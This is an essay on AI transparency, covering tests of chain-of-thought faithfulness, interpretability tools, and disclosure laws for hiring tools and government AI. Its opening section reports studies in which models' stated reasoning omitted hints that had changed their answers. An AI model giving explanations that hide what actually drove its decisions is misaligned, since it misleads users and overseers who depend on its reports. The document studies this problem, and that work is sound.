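1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably changed its answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used six kinds of hint to test whether models' explanations acknowledge the hints that influenced their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

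Young repeated the test on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Models acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency, the lowest rate for any type of hint, and 53.9% of hints that gave the user's opinion. This is worrying for hiring, where a recruiter's casual remark about a candidate could influence the score without appearing in the model's stated reasons.

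The figures depend on how answers are classified, and Young found that three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also uses a single artificial hint, whereas a CV contains hundreds of details that could affect a score. Still, even the best model failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that decided its answers.

Young also found in a keyword search that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. An employer would normally show a candidate only the final answer. An auditor who could read the stored reasoning would probably learn more, which is a practical reason to keep it in the logs.

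### What tracing a model's computation can explain

If a model's own words are unreliable, researchers can try to examine its internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. One technique is circuit tracing. In outline, researchers build a substitute for parts of the model, which represents their activity as "features", patterns that people can often label, such as "gap in employment". They run one prompt and record which features become active. They then estimate how strongly each word and feature contributed to other features and to the next token, and draw the result as a graph.

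For the screening tool, such a graph might show that a career-gap feature pushed the model towards the word "reject". This would be much better evidence than the model's own statement. But *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes circuit tracing as an approximation, because the graph describes the substitute model and covers only one prompt. Each graph also explains the choice of only one token. A 300-word rejection letter has about 400 tokens, so a full account could require hundreds of graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems and warns that partial understanding can create false confidence.

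Other tools translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three of these tools helped to predict a model's behaviour. They first collected surprising behaviour from realistic conversations and edited the prompts to look for its causes. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had been misleading it.

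An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding such links may require methods like circuit tracing, which they did not test.

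They also trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, to test whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. When trained on the same examples, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the test gave no evidence that it does. Larger models might differ, but for now an employer has little reason to treat a model as the most reliable source on its own decisions.

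The simplest method, changing the input and watching the output, was the one that worked. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars. A regulator with access to a screening tool could remove the career gap from a CV, run each version 30 times and compare the scores. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. This would produce a counterfactual explanation expressed as a rate, such as "rejected 24 times out of 30 with the gap and 6 times without it".

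### Which legal demands the methods can meet

The answer depends more on the type of model than on the wording of the law.

| What the rules ask for | Readable model | Opaque model using columns of data | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that would have altered the result, which the CJEU suggested might be enough | Yes | Yes, by running the model again | Partly, as a change in how often it gives a result |
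| The principles actually applied to the person's data (GDPR) | Yes | Approximately, with a disclosed method | Not reliably |
| The main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Yes | Usually | Only if tests confirm them, or a person decided for reasons of their own |
| How each "algorithmic building block" contributes (UNESCO) | Yes | No | No |

Some requirements can be met without an explanation method. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, which the employer can give from its own records of who saw the score, when they saw it and whether they ever overruled one.

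Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, is harder to assess. A developer can give recruiters attributions or heatmaps to interpret, but the experiments suggest that these alone will rarely make recruiters notice a wrong score. An employer that wants real oversight would do better to have recruiters judge some CVs before seeing the scores.

The gap between what the law requires and what explanation methods can supply is widest for language models. The CJEU held that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated, but no court appears to have applied this to a language model that rejects people by itself. If one does, an employer that forwards the model's own explanation will struggle to show that it contains the principles actually applied. The employer could test the stated reason by changing the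 relevant fact in the CV and running the model again. For example, if the model still rejects a candidate after the employer adds four years of experience to the CV, "insufficient experience" was probably not the reason, and the employer should not send that explanation.

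## How disclosure leads to consequences, and where it fails to

Even an accurate explanation, notice, manual or public report changes nothing unless somebody can act on it. Five things have to happen before a disclosure has consequences for whoever made it. The table shows them for the CV-screening tool that scores applicants with career gaps too low.

| Step | In the hiring example | How it can fail |
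|---|---|---|
| 1. The organisation discloses the right fact | The developer reports accuracy for applicants with career gaps | It reports only overall accuracy |
| 2. The fact is true | The figure comes from a proper test | Nobody outside the company can check it |
| 3. Someone able to act reads it | A regulator or a parents' group finds the figure | The figure is on a web page that nobody visits |
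| 4. That reader acts | The regulator questions the employer | It lacks staff, legal powers or a complaint |
| 5. The discloser changes or pays | The developer corrects the tool or pays a fine | The fine costs less than the correction |

One weak step limits the value of all the others. Suppose four of the five steps each succeed 90% of the time, but the fifth succeeds only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 7% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1). Perfecting the four good steps would raise this only to 10%, while improving the weak one to 50% would raise it to 33%. Requiring companies to disclose more facts therefore achieves little if nobody reads them. In practice the steps affect one another, since a company that expects no readers has less reason to check its figures.

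### Targeted transparency

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, analyses 18 policies of "targeted transparency", which require organisations to publish particular facts for a particular purpose. One example is the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Diners see it while deciding where to eat and can easily go elsewhere, so a poor grade loses the owner money until it improves. An inspector awards the grade, so diners don't have to trust the owner's account.

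*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a book's finding that public disclosures often fail or backfire because the information is poor or the disclosing organisations find loopholes. An effective policy changes what users of the information do, and their response then changes the discloser's behaviour as intended.

Job applicants are in a much weaker position than diners. They may not know that a tool scored them, they can't easily turn down an employer when they need work, and the employer loses little if one of them withdraws. When a disclosure is aimed at applicants, someone else, such as a regulator, therefore usually has to complete the last two steps.

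### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues examined laws on AI training data and identified three gaps. One, the specification gap, is between the purpose of a disclosure and what the law requires. They worked out the minimum information needed for each of several purposes. They also distinguished descriptions of a dataset from access to the data, which can mean a yes-or-no answer about one item, a sample, or the whole dataset.

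One of these purposes is to let a person find out whether a model was trained on data about her. Suppose she put her CV on a personal website. California's AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include personal information, and the developer says they do. She now knows the model learned from somebody's personal information, but not whether that included hers. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which would let her submit the CV and learn whether it was in the training data.

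Questioning the model is a poor substitute. If a chatbot recites her old phone number, it may have learned the number from the CV or from another page. If it doesn't, the CV may still have been in the training data, because models do not reproduce everything they learned from. Even a developer searching the data would have to decide what counts as a match, since a search for identical wording would miss a translated or paraphrased copy. If the developer said the CV was not there, only someone with access to the data could confirm it.

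According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy mandates membership access. That is true of AB 2013 and the EU AI Act's training summary, but Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it is processing their personal data, which is close to the question about the CV. A developer could reply that it cannot identify one person among trillions of words, and the GDPR makes an exception for organisations that can show this. The person would then have to dispute the claim without seeing the data.

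The candidate with a career gap needs test results rather than a description of the training data, because a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training or introduce bias in other ways. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) proposes avoiding such mismatches by starting from the questions that a person in a given role needs answered. It applies this approach to a recruitment tool that a municipality and an external auditor were assessing before the municipality began using it.

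Existing disclosures seem to serve AI's builders better than its users. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The researchers recruited many participants online or through their own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public.

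### Enforcement and impact: the example of food labels

Campaigners often call for "nutrition facts" for AI. Shen and colleagues use the history of American food labels to explain their second gap, the enforcement gap, which is the difference between requiring disclosure and getting accurate disclosure.

Food makers write their own labels, and regulators seldom check them. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products had labels with incorrect vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random sampling to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

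Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over labels. Competitors have a motive to check each other's labels, though they choose the cases that suit them. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the juice company POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola over a drink advertised as pomegranate juice. Shen and colleagues cite this ruling and describe the suit as successful, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. Federal authorities were meanwhile investigating POM's own claims that its juice prevented disease.

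Disclosure rules are harder to enforce for AI than for food. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in any packet it buys, but no test of a finished model can produce a full list of its training data. An agency would need access to the developer's records, and staff who could interpret them.

Food labels also illustrate the impact gap, where a disclosure is accurate but does not have the intended effect. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. A manufacturer risks less by declaring sesame unnecessarily than by leaving it out. The labels may be accurate, but people with the allergy have fewer products to choose from.

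Shen and colleagues set three conditions for closing this gap. People must understand the information, they must have alternatives, and their choices must push companies in the intended direction. The second condition is often unmet for AI training data, because most developers of large models train them on as much of the web as they can collect. Alternatives exist, such as Bria AI's model trained only on licensed data, but someone who needs a leading chatbot has little choice.

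Labels can work better under stricter supervision. Shen and colleagues point to Mexico, where the consumer protection agency has withdrawn thousands of products with faulty labels. They recommend standard forms, a clear purpose for each disclosure, and laws to support journalists, academics and charities who can interpret technical documents for everyone else.

### A law without an enforcing agency

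California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data on their websites, but there are gaps in what it specifies and how it is enforced. An early version of the bill called for "a description" of the datasets. After industry objections, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and accepted general ranges instead of exact numbers of data points.

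California's law on disclosing training data names no agency to enforce it and prescribes no standard form. The state's Attorney General could probably act under the general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each undocumented model as one violation, a company that failed to document the training data for ten models would pay at most $25,000. Under the EU's AI Act, a large company can face a fine of €15 million or more for failing to publish a summary of its training data.

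Private lawsuits are unlikely to make developers disclose their training data. An author would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its data, which is harder than showing that it used her book. She could ask the court to order the developer to disclose the data or return her money, but not to pay a penalty. Developers also have a reason to say little, because a detailed summary could help copyright owners sue them for much larger sums.

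The first responses fit these incentives. OpenAI posted a short document that names broad categories of data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that some datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

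xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. Its complaint also says that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues see the same weakness, although they want better disclosure where xAI wants none.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Unlike AB 2013, New York City's Local Law 144 has an enforcing agency and requires test results. Since July 2023, employers that rely on certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity using an "impact ratio", a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

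American employment law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and deserves investigation. A penalty for career gaps could show up in the audit if it affected women more than men. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to correct a biased tool, so its effect depends on what others do with the results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The study found 18 posted reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time.

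These findings do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have notified candidates by email. The law also covers a tool only if its output counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. Two employers could use the same tool in slightly different ways, and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders who find no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, which is the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it is less informative about shops, warehouses and restaurants.

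The published results look surprisingly good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

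Employers have the most financial reason to withhold audits with bad results, which are also the audits most likely to lead to consequences. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination case that uses the published audit as evidence could cost far more.

Candidates could do little with the reports that did appear. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often still failed to find the documents, and none of the reports included enough explanation of the figures to guide a decision. Candidates can ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. They also have no figures on bias among the recruiters who would judge them instead.

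Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found more audits, counting 44 public reports that covered 116 audits by early November 2024. They looked for every report, while the students checked a sample of employers, so the difference between the two counts does not measure growth. Still, 44 reports is few for a city with so many employers.

### The review of New York's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly in response to complaints, but candidates may not know that a tool scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the review's main finding, that enforcement was "ineffective".

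The Comptroller's auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, about automated hiring tools. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department. The auditors also repeated the department's check of audits published by 32 companies and found at least 17 possible problems, where the department had found one. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department had the power to act on the published audits, but it missed most of the possible problems in them.

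The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, have employers demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained funding and staff under a new commissioner. The warning covers consumer and worker protection generally, so it is only indirect evidence that employers that use hiring tools now face closer checks.

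### Public registers of government AI

A government that uses AI to decide on benefits or visas can list its systems in a public register. In an OECD survey of 36 countries, 35 used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had a compulsory register and ten had a voluntary one.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) analysed 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted their contents into 23 types of information, such as a system's purpose, the organisation responsible and whether a person takes part in the decision. Every register named the system and the responsible organisation, but far fewer had fields for the facts needed to challenge a decision.

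| Information | Registers that ask for it |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| External evaluation | France, United States |

Suppose an agency refuses someone a benefit after an AI system flags her application. From most of these registers, she could learn the system's name and which agency runs it, but not whether anyone had evaluated it, which law permits its use or how to appeal.

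Agencies do not always supply the information they are asked for. The American register covers 21 of the 23 types of information, but agencies had filled in only 54.9% of them on average. Argentina's register covers only five types but is complete. An American record still contains more, with roughly 11 or 12 completed items against five. However, its appeals field was often empty, and a person refused a benefit may find information about appeals more useful than several details about the technology.

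Registers may also leave out systems. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register with 168 Dutch records in a European database and could confirm only nine matches. Readers therefore cannot treat either list as complete. Differences in names and definitions explain some of the low overlap, so it does not prove that the Dutch government hid anything. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State's (2026) coverage of a Comptroller's report. A city spokesperson pointed to a record number of tools in the latest annual list, but without an independent check nobody knows how many are missing.

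*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, similarly observes that a government can have an inventory of its AI, a public plan and a duty to give notice while individuals still have no right they can invoke.

### Australia's transparency statements

Since February 2025, many Australian government bodies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether members of the public could find and understand these statements. They collected 110, some from bodies that had published voluntarily, and found no statement for another 30 bodies that may have been required to publish one.

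The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, believed that all 92 bodies it considered bound had complied. Its list included a health agency that had closed in 2014. Bodies face no penalty for publishing nothing, and Australian courts are reluctant to enforce government policies that are not law.

Even a compliant statement may contain little information. The official standard requires bodies to classify uses of AI where the public may interact with it, or be significantly affected by it, "without human review". The Treasury stated that it did not use AI in such ways without human intervention. That would be true if the public never dealt with its AI, if the AI had only minor effects on people, or if it had serious effects but an official checked each result, so taxpayers cannot tell which is the case. Weatherall and colleagues found 19 statements that repeated or paraphrased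 the standard in this way, and they blame the standard's drafting, which combines three questions in one. Another 14 statements did not mention human oversight, although seven of the bodies that published them used AI.

Other bodies under the same rules chose to give more useful answers. IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, disclosed a fully automated tool that the public can use to check trade marks. The Australian Research Council named the official accountable for its AI and gave a phone number.

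In *AI Transparency: Governance Compliance or Stakeholder Requirements?*, Bano and Zowghi (2026) assessed 92 transparency statements against the needs of groups with different levels of exposure to risk and control over decisions. Most statements had the required structure, and they consistently met the criteria that matter to people with a lot of control, such as system managers. There were fewer criteria that matter most to people with high risk and little control, and the statements covered these less fully. Bano and Zowghi call this the "Transparency Illusion", because a complete document can look like success while the people most at risk learn little from it.

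Their ratings depend on how they defined each group's needs, so another definition could change the size of the difference. But Weatherall and colleagues found similar omissions with a simpler method. A third team compiled 101 statements for *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026). Researchers have therefore read the statements carefully, but they cannot compel a government body to answer.

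This will partly change on 10 December 2026, when an amendment to Australia's privacy law will start requiring many government bodies and companies to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. Unlike the AI statements, these disclosures will be a legal duty.

### Where disclosure did have consequences

In several cases, information about AI or its regulation did lead somebody to act.

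| What came to light | Who acted on it | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software at iTutorGroup rejected older applicants | A rejected applicant, then a federal agency | Sue the company | The company paid $365,000 |
| New York City barely enforced Local Law 144 | State Comptroller | Examine the department's work and publish the findings | The department accepted most recommendations |
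| AI developers had not published EU training summaries | Researchers, then the EU's AI Office | Demand documents and, from August 2026, impose fines | Published summaries rose from four in January to 80 in December |
| The public could not easily find Australian AI statements | Researchers, then the Digital Transformation Agency | Publish criticism; publish a list | A central public list by March 2026 |

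The iTutorGroup case went through all the steps without a transparency law. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that brought the lawsuit, an applicant for a tutoring job was rejected after giving her real date of birth. She applied again with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The different results pointed to her age as the reason and gave her evidence she could take to an agency with the power to sue. As *Null Compliance* notes, this case was unusually simple, because the software rejected every applicant above a certain age.

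In all four cases, somebody had something definite to check, such as a date of birth, a hotline or a list of models. Somebody also had the power to change the outcome, or at least good reason to respond. Candidates in New York had nothing definite to check because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied. Readers of Australian statements had documents to check but no power over those who wrote them. Under AB 2013, readers get vague summaries, and no agency is responsible for pursuing complaints.

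These four cases were chosen because they had results, so they cannot show which feature mattered most. The cause of the Australian change is especially uncertain. Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list when they published their early findings in October 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* now provides one, but the agency may already have been planning it. The results also differ in value. iTutorGroup paid money over its treatment of applicants, while the other cases produced more documents or promises of better enforcement.

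A duty to disclose can also change behaviour before anyone reads a disclosure. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with Local Law 144. This removed any bias in the tools from those hiring decisions, but whether candidates are better off depends on how fairly the employer's recruiters now choose, which the law does not require it to measure.

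## The case against maximising transparency, and the replies

Disclosure rules often fail to hold anyone to account. Some critics conclude that transparency is not enough for accountability, others that too much of it does harm, and others that it displaces better measures. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, New York City's law on hiring tools has had few consequences for employers, which supports the first claim. But this does not show that publishing the required audits harmed anyone, or that the city would otherwise have passed a stronger law.

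### Seeing a system without being able to control it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. It questions the assumptions that people who can look inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can govern it.

Access to a system does not always bring understanding of it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had full access to the system but could not say exactly where the problem was. Even when people understand a system, they may not be able to control it, because exposure only changes the behaviour of organisations that fear it. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, have so far resisted calls to be transparent.

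Even complete disclosure describes a system at one moment, and a model that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. Ananny and Crawford add that an AI system includes the people and institutions around the software, so outsiders need to examine those as well as the software itself. Someone with every parameter of the CV-screening tool would still not know that recruiters never open a CV with a score below 50. *Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

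The claim that transparency does not guarantee accountability has the most support of the three, and defenders of disclosure accept it. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) call disclosure an indispensable first step towards accountability, but not a sufficient one. A few clear failures are enough to prove the claim, but they do not show how often transparency helps. They are reasons to add other measures rather than to disclose less.

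### Notices that nobody reads

Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, are much more pessimistic. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, argues that compulsory disclosure has failed in one area after another, "cannot be fixed" and can do more harm than good. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Discourse*, blame this failure on the politics behind disclosure laws, the incentives of those who must disclose, and people's limited ability to use the information they receive.

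*TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, recounts its imagined day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure. This person pauses the television to read the fine print in an advertisement and then has to read closely through breakfast. AI notices would add to this reading. If a job seeker sends 60 applications and each employer's notice takes ten minutes to read, she needs ten hours for the notices. If only one of them would change what she does, she spends those ten hours to learn one useful fact. A legislator who looks at a single notice sees only ten minutes of reading, so each new duty seems reasonable.

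The argument that few people read disclosures is strong for notices to individuals but weaker for documents with specialist readers. Hardly any ChatGPT users will read OpenAI's training summary, but the researchers who grade such summaries do. Users who don't read it can still benefit if a specialist finds a fault and gets the company to correct it.

### How openness can do harm

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures that openness can damage the trust it is supposed to build. She saw deception, not secrecy, as the threat to trust. Patients confide in doctors, and friends trust each other without knowing everything about each other. O'Neill (2002) wrote in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that transparency destroys secrecy but may do nothing to stop people from lying.

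Transparency may make people less honest in what they write. O'Neill observes that employers and head teachers may write bland references if they know that others will see them. Similarly, a tester at an AI company might write "this tool is unfair to parents returning to work" in a private memo, but "results vary between groups" in a public report. If the report replaced the memo, the company's own managers would lose a clear warning.

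Disclosing too much can also hide what matters. Ananny and Crawford describe a tactic that other researchers call strategic opacity, in which an organisation releases so much material that readers cannot find the important part. For example, a developer could answer a regulator's request for test results with 40,000 pages, burying the one unfavourable table.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern studied audits of British universities and asked what visibility conceals. An audit makes part of an institution's work visible, such as selected publications, which gives the institution a reason to favour that part. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) borrows an example from the organisational theorist Haridimos Tsoukas. Regulations from 1993 required British local authorities to publish 152 performance indicators. The indicator for helping elderly people with meals counted home helps,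 so an authority could improve its score only by providing more of them, even though some people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave.

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen worries that requiring experts to justify every decision in public terms can stop them from using what they know, because they often notice things they cannot explain to the public. An experienced caseworker might rightly sense that an odd benefits claim is honest but be unable to cite a rule that supports this judgement. Nguyen accepts that freeing experts from this requirement also lets them cheat or act on their biases.

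The evidence for these harms is uneven. O'Neill notes that reported distrust grew in the same years as openness, but this does not show that openness caused it. She also argues in the same lectures that opinion polls are poor evidence of whether people trust less. The evidence on indicators is better because it includes specific cases, but many of these involved rankings or funding as well as publication. A university that loses money over a low score has a stronger reason to chase the indicator than a company that only publishes a list of data sources.

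More direct evidence comes from the experiments described earlier, in which people lost trust in those who admitted using AI, and seeing a model's formula made participants worse at correcting an obvious mistake. These results show that some disclosures to certain readers can do harm, but not that there is a general level beyond which more information is bad.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

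Some limits on disclosure protect other people's interests. Publishing the past applications that trained a hiring tool would help researchers look for bias, but it would also expose the applicants' personal information. Publishing the tool's code could help a competitor copy it, and publishing the details of a security filter could help an attacker get past it. Ananny and Crawford mention an early example of this last worry, Leonardo da Vinci's refusal to publish his submarine designs because he feared people would use them for murder.

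*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how two American states resolved such conflicts in opposite ways. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to explain to the state regulator how they use outside data about consumers in predictive models. The regulator may use this information but not publish it, which protects customers' privacy and insurers' methods. Campaigners therefore have to rely on the regulator to spot discrimination, although it oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff.

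Idaho's 2019 law covers tools that estimate whether an accused person will commit another crime or miss a court date if released before trial. Anyone may inspect and test the documents and data used to build such a tool, and its developer cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. Idaho had good reason to be stricter because a wrong score can help put someone in jail. But when O'Shaughnessy looked for effects more than three years later, he could not establish a clear change. The state's largest county still used a simple questionnaire, and he found no evidence that other counties had adopted more sophisticated tools.

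Privacy can also conflict with accountability when an organisation collects too little data. Many insurers avoid asking about race, partly because the question could alarm customers, but this makes it harder to test whether their models discriminate. US federal regulators require some mortgage lenders to collect demographic data to help reveal discrimination.

Trade secrets deserve less protection when the customer is a public authority. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about algorithms they had outsourced, and that one minister referred questions about an algorithm's quality to the supplier. Secrecy then keeps information from the body that must answer for the decision, as well as from competitors. Busuioc and colleagues suggest that authorities buy only from suppliers that give up trade-secret protection. The Knight First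 Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* similarly proposes that agencies make data-sharing a condition of their contracts.

### Publishing the rules of a fraud detector

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed how much harm secrecy can do. To help assess claims, the tax authority used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. According to Busuioc and colleagues, officials told people who tried to challenge the system that they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

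But complete openness would also have a drawback. Suppose a benefits agency looks for people who falsely claim to live at an empty address. Its system gives 5 points for very low water use, 3 for a recent move and 2 for a missing tenancy agreement, and flags anyone with 7 points or more. It flags 3,000 people, of whom 1,200 are cheating and 1,800 are honest.

If the agency publishes these rules, an honest claimant can see what counted against her and explain that she works away from home four nights a week. But someone who claims for an empty flat can leave a tap running to avoid being flagged. If half of the 1,200 cheats do this, the system flags 600 cheats and the same 1,800 honest people. Honest people then make up 75% of those flagged, up from 60%. Evasion costs the agency money and makes each flag weaker evidence of fraud.

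The balance changes with who receives the information and what exactly they receive.

| Who receives it | What they receive | Help to wrongly flagged people | Help to cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | The existence of the check and the types of data it uses | Some: they know what to ask about | Little |
| A flagged claimant | Her own data and the facts that led to the flag | A lot: she can correct or explain them | Some: people could combine their letters to work out the rules |
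| The public | Error rates for different groups | Some: journalists can spot unfair patterns | Almost none |
| The public | The exact points and threshold | A lot | A lot |
| A court or regulator, in confidence | The rules, the data and all the results | A lot, if it acts | Almost none, unless somebody leaks them |

An honest claimant mainly needs the reasons for her own flag and confirmation from someone with full access that they are true. She does not need the threshold to be made public in advance. Publishing error rates gives her some protection if the regulator does nothing, and it would not help a cheat learn to avoid a flag by running the tap.

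The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), an essay by the data scientist Eli Talbert, offers a test for such cases. Revealing a system's criteria to the people it evaluates is risky when they have strong incentives to game it, they can work out how their data affect the result, and the system measures something other than what it is meant to find. The water rule meets all three conditions. When they apply, Talbert would give the details to regulators instead, but would still tell people that an algorithm was involved, which general kinds of information it used and how to challenge the result.

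Busuioc and colleagues reply that gaming is often a sign of a poor rule. They draw on Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who favours readable models, and give water use as an example of a weak proxy that invites evasion. In a well-designed system, people who try to improve their score also do what the system is meant to encourage. People cannot easily change other facts, such as their past record.

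Both sides use credit scores as an example but draw opposite lessons. Talbert points to an industry that helps people raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy. Rudin points out that someone who pays off an overdraft to improve her score becomes a better risk. Each is right about different inputs, because paying off a debt lowers the risk, while moving it between several cards may change only the score.

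An agency that fears gaming should therefore consider changing the rule before hiding it. It could compare claims with tax records, which a claimant cannot alter by using more water, or visit a random sample of addresses, which deters fraud even if everyone knows about the visits. Secrecy is easier to justify when no such alternative works, as may be true of some security screening.

### Whether disclosure displaces better measures

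The claim that transparency crowds out stronger rules is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done instead. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges policymakers to decide which social problems need a meaningful response and what would help. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* argues that algorithmic transparency creates false hope and obscures the real politics.

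Idaho's law is the clearest example of how this might happen. The original bill would also have banned tools that were not "free from bias". Opponents asked who would judge that and who would pay for the assessments, and a computer science professor explained that definitions of fairness conflict. The bill narrowly cleared committee. Legislators then removed the ban and passed the remaining transparency rules almost unanimously, even though they still disagreed about whether a problem existed.

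The record is consistent with both a critic's view that disclosure let Idaho's legislators avoid a decision about bias and a defender's view that the ban would have failed and left the state with nothing. The EU AI Act at least shows that disclosure need not displace other rules, because it combines disclosure with bans, testing duties and fines.

Disclosure can also shift work and responsibility onto the people it informs. Ananny and Crawford object that transparency expects individuals to find and interpret information. O'Shaughnessy argues that Idaho's law effectively moves the burden of oversight from the government to researchers and civil society groups. If an employer warns candidates that its tool handles career gaps badly, a parent who is rejected because of such a gap may be told that she knew about the problem when she applied. The warning gives her another thing to worry about,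 while the employer has not fixed or replaced the tool, though it could have.

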